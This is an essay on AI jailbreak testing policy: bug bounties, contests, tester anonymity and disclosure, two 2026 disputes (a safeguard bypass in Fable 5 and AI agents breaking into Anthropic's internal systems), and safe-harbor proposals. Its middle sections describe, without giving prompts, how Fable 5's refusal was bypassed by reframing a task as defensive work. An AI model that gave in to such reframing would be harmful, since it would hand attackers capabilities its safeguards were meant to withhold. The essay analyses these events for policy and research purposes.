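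Two redesigned versions each yielded about one high-risk flaw per 113,000 queries. Nobody in the bounty found a jailbreak for the second version that answered all eight questions at close to full detail. But experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, after substantial effort and with automated tools. Anthropic may well have known these experts, so their success isn't evidence that strangers find more than invited testers. It does suggest that a bounty can miss flaws that other experts find under different conditions.

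Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final version in more than 1,700 hours, and it flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It performed much better than the 2025 systems, and the public trial is now outdated as evidence that Claude is easy to break.

Other companies' safeguards haven't all improved as much. Safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that one of them helped find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques. Published jailbreaks therefore remain useful to honest testers, and presumably to attackers, long after they first appear.

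Bounty programs that buy jailbreaks privately can also find more of them than become public. In June 2026, a narrow jailbreak for hacking tasks led the US government to cut off access to Fable 5. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for flaws in AI models, wrote in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it had eleven others before that one became public. It expected to find dozens more once testers around the world regained access to the model. 0DIN is advertising its own service with these claims.

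### Contests for thousands of people

At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, about 2,200 people tried to make eight companies' models misbehave. They used the organizers' computers, so they didn't need accounts with the AI companies. DEF CON also sells tickets for cash without asking for a name. Someone could therefore test a leading model anonymously with its maker's permission, which almost no bounty allows.

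Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a larger contest in March and April 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can keep trying. A company would struggle to commission that many attempts from a handful of contractors.

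A big contest also preserves failed attempts, which lone testers rarely publish. These are useful for measuring how often a safeguard holds, but the organizers decide who gets the data. Pliny agreed to design a track for another contest, HackAPrompt, on the condition that the organizers release the dataset, and he says they did.

Informal communities contribute research that is harder to count. Pliny's Discord server had about 40,000 members by the end of 2025. His colleague John V said on the podcast that several AI security startups build their products by copying what people post there. Those companies get the work for free from people who may never have shown anyone an ID.

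### Where anonymity ends

When testers have to give their names, it is usually because they are being paid. A US company generally has to collect tax details from anyone it pays, and it can't legally pay people on government sanctions lists, so it has to know whom it is paying. Many programs also exclude minors or require a parent's consent, partly because courts often won't hold a minor to a contract.

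A platform such as HackerOne can collect a tester's tax forms and send her the money while the AI company sees only her handle. A court could still order the platform to disclose her name.

An unpaid program has less need to ask testers who they are. Anthropic's program for jailbreaks that unlock hacking help from Fable 5 offers no money, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit to it without signing a nondisclosure agreement. This suits testers who value privacy more than a reward, but a serious jailbreak can take weeks of work, and many of the people with the most reason to hide can't afford to do that work unpaid.

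Testers can avoid publicity more easily than paperwork. OpenAI's policy (2025) is to credit people who report software flaws, under their name or an alias, if they ask. But the policy excludes jailbreaks, so a pseudonymous jailbreaker can't use it to build a record of official credits.

A reporter may also need protection from other companies, because a flaw in one product often affects another. GitHub promises not to give a reporter's name or contact details to an affected third party without her written permission. It may share the substance of her report, but only after telling her and getting the other company's written commitment not to sue her or contact the police over it. This is one of the better protections available, and it would suit AI flaws that affect several developers' models. GitHub acknowledges that a court could still order it to share information despite its objections.

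None of this hides a tester from the company that receives the report, since a quoted prompt can lead back to her account.

### Publication without accountability

The most serious objection to anonymous testing is that someone can publish a working jailbreak and never be held responsible for what others do with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons, explosives and planning attacks. A method that gets a model to answer dangerous questions across a whole field would be far more useful to such a group than one that gets it to write rude lyrics.

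People who publish flaws at once often reply that they have no better way to report them, and there is good evidence for this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies require testers to be accepted into a program and sign a nondisclosure agreement with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A tester who has signed may not be free to warn another company that the same method works on its model.

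Google takes jailbreak reports through the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and got no acknowledgment. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI privately and under his own name, by emailing the address the company had published. He included redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply, and his report made no visible difference.

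The lack of a good reporting channel justifies some impatience, but not publishing a working jailbreak prompt. A tester can announce that a jailbreak exists and describe the kind of harm while keeping the prompt to herself, as Pliny said he was doing in July 2026. She loses some credibility because nobody can check the claim, so readers are much more likely to believe her if she uses an established alias than an anonymous account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a similar compromise for nondisclosure agreements. Testers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

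Testers don't always live up to their stated principles about openness. According to the podcast's show notes, BT6 isn't interested in work whose data it can't release. But John V told the hosts, "We're open source up until we can't be," and said the group will sometimes take work under a contract that forbids disclosure if that gets it access to the newest technology.

### Extortion and cover for attackers

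An anonymous person who finds a serious flaw can demand money for silence. Two hackers did this in 2016 after copying data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers, and Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty program before it knew their real names. Both hackers later pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing the crime.

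Anonymity helped the hackers threaten Uber, but Uber did much of the damage itself by treating extortion as research. A company can pay people who report flaws under aliases and still refuse to pay anyone who threatens it.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious researcher has a reason to sell it on a black market. This supports paying more people, including some whom the company hasn't selected in advance. It less clearly supports paying people who stay anonymous, because the company couldn't tell whether they had already sold the same jailbreak to somebody else.

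Attackers might also hide among testers. If thousands of strangers are probing a model, its maker will find it harder to notice the one who wants to build a weapon, and that person, if caught, can claim to have been doing research. Contests largely avoid the detection problem by running the tests on a separate system with chosen questions. For the invited round, Anthropic picked questions whose answers would not be hazardous, so a tester could show that a method worked without collecting dangerous instructions.

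Attackers can already claim to be testing for flaws, but this excuse does them little good if they stay anonymous, because they have to come forward before anyone can consider it. If every honest stranger stopped probing public models, attackers would continue. The company's logs would then be easier to read, but it would hear about fewer flaws.

### Floods of worthless reports

An offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw will also attract many bad reports. The project behind curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, started paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped the payments at the end of January 2026 because he and a small team were spending too much time on false reports, many of them written with AI.

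The bounty had been a success for years. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000. But by Stenberg's account, the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025, so the team had to read at least twenty reports to find a real flaw, up from about seven.

Stenberg stopped paying for reports but kept accepting them from the public, which was probably the right choice for curl. An identity check would have helped less, because someone with a valid passport can still submit whatever a chatbot wrote. A tester's record is a better filter than a legal name, and testers can build a record under a handle. But favoring established handles makes it harder for newcomers to be heard, so a program that does this should still give them a way in, such as a limited number of reports from each new account.

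AI companies are also better placed than curl to handle a flood of reports. They can run a submitted prompt many times and have software grade the answers before anyone reads the report. The grader will make some mistakes, as Anthropic's did, and people will learn to exploit it, so staff still have to check the most important reports. But companies that sell software for reading and writing can't very plausibly claim that they have no way to sort the reports they receive.

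## What happens when a test or its finding is disputed?

Vetting is appealing partly because a company that knows who its testers are can call them, ask for their evidence and agree with them on what to do next. But in two disputes in 2026, Anthropic knew who had done the testing and still argued publicly about the results. The earlier dispute made Anthropic's newest public model unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks.

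### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

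At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from going abroad. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) noted that the order even covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

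The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic wrote the same day that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was behind the order, but this was partly a guess.

Anthropic later named the source in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that the government had become aware of their report. Amazon is a Glasswing partner and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so the report came from an established business partner rather than an anonymous stranger.

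How the report reached the government is less certain. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concerns to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, which cites Fortune. Anthropic's account leaves out who told the government and what terms Amazon was testing under. Amazon may have bypassed an agreed reporting process, or there may not have been one that covered this kind of finding.

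### Was it a jailbreak at all?

Anthropic privately sent the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. She created Microsoft's first bug bounties and sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris describes the study in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with known security flaws and added new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an older Anthropic model, Opus, to look for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary defensive work. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

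She didn't think this was a bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and in her view Fable 5 had done that.

Anthropic took a position between hers and the government's. It accepted that Amazon had bypassed a safeguard but called the bypass minor. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it made Fable 5's margin larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic said Amazon's method got some requests within this margin through, but nothing dangerous.

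When a company blocks more harmless requests, there are more harmless jailbreaks to find. A very cautious company may therefore receive more reports that sound alarming, which makes jailbreak counts harder to interpret.

Anthropic supported its view by trying the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

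Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because its product was off the market. But the claim is specific, and Amazon and the government had the report and could check it. Anthropic's first statement was weaker evidence, because in it the company described the flaws as minor and "previously known" and didn't mention the exploit code until a later account on June 30. An official who had read about that code would have had some reason to distrust the first statement.

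More than a hundred security professionals sided with Anthropic and called for the government to withdraw the order, Techzine reported. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2026), they disputed that Fable gave attackers a unique "uplift" over other AI models, arguing that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the year before. However, Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and wrote that her colleagues had signed without seeing it. Their letter is good evidence of what defenders lose without the model, but weak evidence about what Amazon found.

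### What the government got

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

In the meantime Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which is roughly the drawback she had predicted.

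Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, and said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations. So the government's decision to lift the controls doesn't show who was right about the original finding. Officials may have concluded that Amazon's discovery was trivial, or they may have still considered it serious but been satisfied with the new filter and the promises. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

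The Commerce Department has its own experts on this subject at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says they tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had people who could have assessed the report before it sent the letter, but it's unclear whether anyone asked them.

### Who decides how bad it is?

The Commerce Department made its decision in June, and its letter to Anthropic included no standard for the company to meet. Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The last column of the table is a rough attempt to apply the draft's four criteria to Amazon's finding.

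| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Amazon's finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | It takes even experts well beyond existing tools | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Probably low |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on a single prompt, or within a try or two | Mixed, since the request was simple but the rest took manual work |
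| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | Low at first, high within days |

The last score rose because of the dispute. After the government pulled two famous models over a jailbreak, many people wanted to know what it was, and the press soon described it.

A scale like this would probably have shortened the argument. Both sides seem to have cared most about capability gain, and they could have spent the first weekend running Amazon's tests on other models. But the draft doesn't settle who assigns the scores. A company that grades jailbreaks of its own product has a conflict of interest, as does a company that decides whether its critics acted in good faith. The government might not have been neutral either, since it had fought with Anthropic over military uses of Claude earlier that year.

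A score also does not determine what should happen next. Anthropic proposes to begin emergency measures immediately for the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. A government might reasonably want to act before that point. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process Congress has written into law, with clear rules and a technical basis. In June, its visible remedy was to negotiate. It could send people to Washington, which an independent tester could not do if an official misread her report.

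### Testers with the wrong passport

For testers outside the United States, the order was harsher than any ban an AI company had imposed, because it applied regardless of what they had done. It also covered foreigners inside the country. As worded, it would have barred most staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before the launch.

US organizations also got access back earlier. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international Glasswing partners.

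American testers lost Fable 5 as well, but only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls for that (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). If companies build them, the next order could cut off only foreigners. That would do less damage overall, but it would be worse for foreign testers because far fewer American customers would complain.

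Moussouris had seen export rules catch security researchers before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries on which technology exports to control, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was broad enough to cover people reporting flaws to each other across borders. She was one of the US experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work.

### Cathedral gets in through the side door

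The other dispute concerned Anthropic's internal systems more than its models. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, told Anthropic in October 2026 that Cathedral's AI agents had entered those systems. Its founders came from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. Most of the public information comes from the Washington Post, which read a draft of Cathedral's report. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) summarizes the story in detail.

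Cathedral ran its agents under Anthropic's bug bounty. In less than 12 hours, the agents found a way in through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for sales and administration. They reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and workplace chats on Slack about advanced AI models.

Anthropic confirmed much of this. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), it said Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, HR and IT systems. Those systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic said the intruders hadn't reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of the AI systems or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

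Anthropic added that Cathedral had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software without success before it turned to the outside products, which makes the 12 hours somewhat less impressive. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the vendor confirmed a fix, and told federal officials what had happened.

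The two companies agree on much of what happened, but not on how serious it was or how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, not fully complying with the bounty's rules, and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. It had also told the software vendors about the flaws and kept their names out of its report.

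Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation and thought Cathedral had found a major problem. He said every company runs risks when it connects outside software to its systems, but that Anthropic could have handled them better. His assessment supports Cathedral on the severity of the problem but has no bearing on whether Cathedral acted properly, because a tester can break the rules and still find something important.

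### Which rules?

Anthropic didn't name the rule that Cathedral had broken, at least in the statements that 凤凰网 reports. Its published bounty policy suggests several possibilities.

Scope is one issue, because Anthropic can't authorize attacks on the company that made its sales software. If Cathedral's agents attacked that vendor's servers, Cathedral needed the vendor's permission too. If they only exploited the way Anthropic had set up the software, Cathedral has a better case that it stayed within scope.

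Another is the rule against exploiting a flaw further than needed to prove it exists. Reading one salary record would prove that salary records were accessible. Cathedral saw several kinds of sensitive material. That might be excessive, or it might be the minimum if each kind sat in a separate system and needed separate proof. Outsiders can't tell which without the logs.

The charge of incomplete disclosure is the most serious one if it is true, because a company that doesn't know everything an intruder touched can't be sure it has cleaned up. But any omission may have been unintentional. AI agents can take a great many actions in 12 hours, and their operators may not have read them all. That would be careless, and the company could fairly complain about it, but it wouldn't be dishonest.

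Publication without Anthropic's written confirmation may also have been an issue, since the Post had a draft within weeks of Cathedral's report to Anthropic. But Anthropic may have agreed to the timing, or its complaint may have been unrelated to the timing.

If Anthropic, which has the final say on good faith, ruled against Cathedral, Cathedral would lose Anthropic's promise not to sue. It would then be much more exposed under the CFAA than someone who had jailbroken a chatbot, because its agents had entered systems that held other people's data. 凤凰网's October 29 article mentions no lawsuit. Anthropic's contact with federal officials isn't a request for charges, since companies often notify the government of a breach.

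A public accusation of rule-breaking can hurt a security firm even if no lawsuit follows, because the firm depends on its clients' trust. Cathedral could probably withstand one, since it had raised $160 million and, according to a senior official in the Trump administration, three federal agencies had recently hired it. A lone bounty hunter accused of the same thing might never get another invitation and would have no obvious place to appeal.

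The same official, who asked not to be named, was alarmed that a new company had got in so quickly and worried that foreign rivals might soon do the same. That worry is sensible, but he wasn't neutral, because by his own account the administration was also working with Cathedral on exercises about AI threats.

Each party's view of severity closely matched its interests. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and Anthropic wants customers to feel safe. The nearest thing to independent judgment came in June from Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen, and in October from Stamos, whom a newspaper had chosen. Nobody had to accept either conclusion.

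### Does fear of a withdrawal keep testers quiet?

Security Affairs argued after the June order that every leading AI company now has to consider that any disclosed flaw, however narrow, could get its model pulled. Testers might worry about this too. Suppose a tester who uses Fable 5 every day to find bugs for a living notices a minor way around one of its filters. Reporting it might earn her some credit, but with bad luck it could also get the model pulled, leaving her and her colleagues without it.

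She could report it only to Anthropic, but Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. That promise is reasonable, and a minor finding shouldn't trigger it, but she would be relying on other people to decide what counts as "significant", which is what went wrong in June.

Fear could also distort reports in the other direction. A competitor, or anyone else who wants a model gone, now knows that an alarming report to the right official can get it taken off the market.

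There is little direct evidence that any of this has changed what testers do. Pliny the Liberator withheld a universal jailbreak in July, shortly after Fable 5 came back, but he said he did so to let companies respond. Reporting has also become easier in some ways. Because of the June episode, Anthropic opened its HackerOne program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic could publish how many reports it received before and after June, though the new program would make the two figures hard to compare.

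I suspect the effect is strongest on minor findings, where the tester has least to gain by reporting. Testers can reduce the risk a little by running the same request on other companies' models before they call a result serious. According to Moussouris, the researchers compared three models, all Anthropic's. A comparison with GPT-5.5 in the original report would have given officials some of the evidence that Anthropic had to produce after they had acted.

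## Can protection rest on conduct instead of identity?

Anthropic knew who had done the testing in both of the 2026 disputes, but knowing this resolved little. The disputes were about what the testers had found and, in Cathedral's case, how they had behaved. A proposal made shortly before ChatGPT's release would base protection on behavior alone. Testers who followed certain rules would be protected regardless of who they were, and someone would check their compliance afterwards.

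### From Facebook ads to chatbots

Alex Abdo and four co-authors made the proposal about social media in a January 2022 white paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University. Two New York University researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, had studied disinformation on Facebook with a browser plug-in that collected the ads consenting users saw. Facebook told them in 2020 that this broke its terms. When they wouldn't stop, it suspended their accounts, which also cut them off from the tools it offered to researchers. The Institute represented the pair in the dispute, so it wasn't a neutral observer.

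The Institute had already asked Facebook in 2018 to add an exception to its terms. Facebook considered this for months and refused, saying it couldn't tell good-faith uses of such tools from bad-faith ones. The white paper therefore proposes that Congress pass a bill barring civil claims and criminal charges against anyone who collects certain information from a platform for a project meant to inform the public. To qualify, the person would have to protect users' privacy, use the information only for that purpose, and avoid putting a material burden on the platform.

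The bill protects anyone whose project meets its conditions, because people without formal credentials do a lot of useful work and it's notoriously hard to define a journalist or a researcher. A platform or government that got to define those words could use the definition against its critics. The drawback is that if a platform sues a tester, she has to prove to a court that her project met the conditions.

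Longpre and colleagues adapted the idea to AI two years later and split it into a legal part, covering lawsuits, and a technical part, covering accounts. Under the technical part, companies would agree not to limit research for hurting their interests. They would also agree to run an access program with independent and timely review, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate people they had penalized for good-faith work.

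In return, testers would stay within scope, avoid disrupting the service and follow the usual rules on reporting flaws and waiting to publish. A tester who came across someone else's data would have to stop, report it immediately and delete her copies.

The two versions suit different people. The Institute's bill suits journalists because it protects people only if they use the information to inform the public. It wouldn't protect a bounty hunter who told only the company. It also wouldn't protect someone who gave a dangerous jailbreak to a government testing institute, because it forbids passing the information to a government entity. Longpre and colleagues' version suits security researchers, who are used to telling the company first. A reporter who won't give a company three months' notice of a story about its chatbot could have trouble qualifying.

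### Does it give attackers anything new?

Both proposals claim that a safe harbor wouldn't enable malicious use any more than its absence does. This holds up well for the legal half. A company can sue an attacker it manages to find with or without a safe harbor, because stealing data or using a jailbreak to build a weapon breaks the safe harbor's conditions. The attacker might make the case slower and more expensive by pleading that he was doing research, but he would have to prove that he was.

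Judging people by their conduct afterwards deters only those the company can find. If a company has a 1 in 50 chance of identifying an attacker and collecting $100,000 from him, his expected loss is $2,000, which won't deter anyone who expects to make more. Lawsuits in general have this weakness, and giving up the right to sue honest testers doesn't change a company's poor odds against attackers.

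The technical half is different because a ban works even if the company never learns the user's name. If a company promised to review research accounts before suspending them, an attacker posing as a researcher would keep his access during the review, an advantage he doesn't have now. A promise to suspend first and reinstate honest people quickly would help him much less.

Some harm also can't be undone. If a person gets working instructions for a pathogen, a later ruling that he acted in bad faith won't take them back. That is a good reason to vet people before they probe an AI system about pathogens, but it doesn't justify vetting people who only want to test whether a chatbot will swear.

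*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to Congress by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), makes the stronger claim that safety testing carries no additional safety risks, arguing that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. Adversaries with large budgets probably will, but a lone criminal might not until a tester publishes them. The original paper is more careful and acknowledges in an appendix that others may weigh the risks differently and that the trade-offs need more empirical study.

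### Where identity comes back in

The Knight First Amendment Institute answers Facebook's objection by pointing to other laws that separate good uses of sensitive data from bad ones, such as American health privacy law and European data protection law. These examples suggest that people can draw the distinction, but they often draw it in advance, which makes the examples less helpful. American researchers who want medical records without patients' consent normally need a review board's approval first. The EU's Digital Services Act, which the Institute also cites, opens platform data to vetted researchers.

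Longpre and colleagues face the same difficulty. They concede that an exemption from account enforcement "may need to be reviewed in advance", and their appendix sketches a process for this. Researchers would register each project with their names, account key, institution, sensitive topics and timeline. When the company's system flagged an account, staff would look for a matching form, and the company could suspend the account if there was none.

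If there was a form, staff would check whether the account belonged to a recognized research institution, whether the violations fitted the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. A hobbyist could follow the plan and the disclosure rules and still fail for lack of an institution. Stanford HAI's brief, by several of the same people, describes the technical half as protecting "vetted researchers". So the best-known proposal for judging testers by their conduct does so mainly in court, while protection for their accounts, where most testers are likeliest to be harmed, still depends on who they are.

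I don't think protection has to rest on identity. A company could let people register a plan under a handle and compare the plan with what the account then does. An attacker could register too, but he would be telling the company what he meant to ask, and the company could still refuse plans on the most dangerous subjects.

### Letting a university vouch

Companies could also let outside organizations vet researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest universities, government bodies or nonprofits such as EleutherAI, with help from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power with researchers. Each organization would receive keys to the model, approve its own people and answer for any misuse that the company traced to those keys.

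Letting outside partners choose the testers takes the decision away from a company that has reason to prefer friendly ones, but a university partner would then have to read the applications and take the blame if a student leaked a jailbreak. University lawyers tend to be cautious, so the partner might refuse the same awkward projects that the company would have refused. Longpre and colleagues also worry that companies would pick only a few partners and leave out their critics. A hobbyist would have nobody to ask unless a nonprofit was willing to judge her on her work.

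Social media researchers have tried versions of this with mixed results. The University of Michigan served as the trusted intermediary for research on Meta's user data, some of which appeared in the journal *Science*. Social Science One, an initiative to give vetted researchers Facebook data, went worse, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The first data took almost two years to arrive, several funders withdrew, and Facebook later admitted that the dataset contained major errors. Vetting the researchers did not ensure that Facebook would provide accurate data on time. An AI tester with a working key depends less on the company, since she produces her own data by prompting the model.

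### Someone else to appeal to

A company that wants to keep control of access could still let an outsider review its refusals and bans. Longpre and colleagues suggest an impartial reviewer, published criteria and a time limit, such as 30 days. Most of the burden would fall on the company, which would have to pay for the reviews and show the reviewer its records.

People appealed 398,000 Anthropic bans in the first half of 2026, too many for any outside body to read carefully. If 1% of those appeals involved research, there would be about 22 a day, which six people could handle at two hours each. It would be hard to keep the other 99% from claiming research too, but a research plan registered before the ban would be fairly good evidence that a claim was true.

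Review would also fail if the company chose a reviewer who depended on its fees, or ignored the reviewer's decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act gives social media users a weak form of review. They can challenge a suspension before a certified outside body, but the platform doesn't have to accept the result. No AI company is known to have given an independent body the final decision on researchers' bans.

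### Hiding the name, or doing without it

An intermediary could check a tester's passport and keep her name from the AI company. Bounty platforms already do this for payments, but the tester's own account can still reveal who she is, so the intermediary would need to supply the account too. A nonprofit might issue a key to "tester 41", and the company would see everything she did with it without learning who she was. The nonprofit would forward her reports and cut her off if the company showed that she was misusing the key.

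Under this arrangement, the intermediary would pay for the queries, be held responsible for misuse and have to respond to court orders for names. A break-in could expose every tester at once, and some governments would want a list of people who probe AI systems. The intermediary could delete the documents after checking them, but then it couldn't identify an attacker later. No major AI company is known to have agreed to such a scheme.

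A lasting pseudonym avoids the list. The handle works like a deposit that its owner loses if she misbehaves. If it brings her $30,000 a year in bounties and contracts, she has little reason to risk it by selling a minor jailbreak for $1,000, but that income wouldn't be enough to deter her from selling one to a criminal group for $1 million. The system also disadvantages newcomers, who have no deposit yet. Companies will use a handle's record when they read reports, as HackerOne's scores show, but none is known to consult it before closing an account.

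### Open tests and restricted subjects

A tiered system would let anyone test a chatbot for racist answers or bad medical advice under any name, and would require vetting only for the most dangerous topics. The tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI run for security work differ because they sort people who have already applied, and even the lowest tier requires ID.

Someone has to decide which conduct is protected, and a company that decides alone has a reason to restrict too much. The Fable 5 dispute shows how hard this decision is for hacking, because an expert saw ordinary defensive work in a finding that officials treated as a national security problem.

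Jailbreaks also carry over from one subject to another. A tester who finds a trick that makes a model swear may suspect that it would work for toxins too. The rules would have to let her report that suspicion and leave the company to confirm it. Harmless stand-in questions would help, as they did in Anthropic's invited round. The main drawback is that the public would lose uninvited scrutiny of the subjects where a failure matters most.

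### What the EU Code promises

Companies have already accepted a limited version of conduct-based protection in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. SpaceXSI, then called xAI, signed the relevant chapter, on safety and security.

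In that chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. That appears to cover both lawsuits and bans. The five conditions all concern conduct. Evaluators must not:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- intentionally misuse confidential user data
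- intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- ignore the company's published disclosure procedure

The procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. A jailbreak for weapons instructions would probably qualify, so the limit is most useful for findings that are embarrassing but not dangerous. Anthropic's bounty policy has no such limit, though the company could use a separate procedure for evaluators.

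The Code's promise not to retaliate probably doesn't cover testers whom a company hasn't approved. The Code tells signatories to give an adequate number of evaluators free access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and to publish criteria for assessing applications. The ban on retaliation comes shortly afterwards and refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means the people a company has let in. An uninvited tester could argue that the phrase also describes her, but relying on that argument would be risky. For testers without approved access, the Code mentions anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties only as examples of ways to monitor a model.

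The duty to provide access covers only the most advanced models, and a company can skip it for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. The Code also doesn't give evaluators an obvious way to enforce the promise themselves, so they would presumably complain to the EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules. Enforcement was due to start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

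Who counts as qualified is also unsettled. In its June *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission was still asking experts how independent and how qualified outside evaluators should be. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’*, reported that the Commission's network might produce a shortlist of approved reviewers. A shortlist would make it easier for companies to choose reviewers, but it could also shrink the protected group. Partnership on AI, in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, wants later versions of the code to include "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators", so it evidently doesn't think the present promise is enough.

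### A defense written into law

A statute can bind prosecutors and third parties, which a company's promise cannot do. Belgium and Portugal have tried this for security research. Much of the burden falls on the tester, who may have to hire a lawyer, give her name and prove that she qualifies. Even with a statute, she can remain locked out of the platform. The Knight First Amendment Institute's bill lets platforms keep their technical barriers and build new ones, so it wouldn't have reopened Edelson's and McCoy's accounts.

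A version of that bill became part of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy introduced, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes the Introduction of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. The text before the U.S. Congress combines both approaches: one section gives immunity to "qualified researchers", and another creates a general safe harbor for social media research. Klyman and colleagues thought the bill probably excluded the main generative AI services, and in June 2024 they asked Congress to add them.

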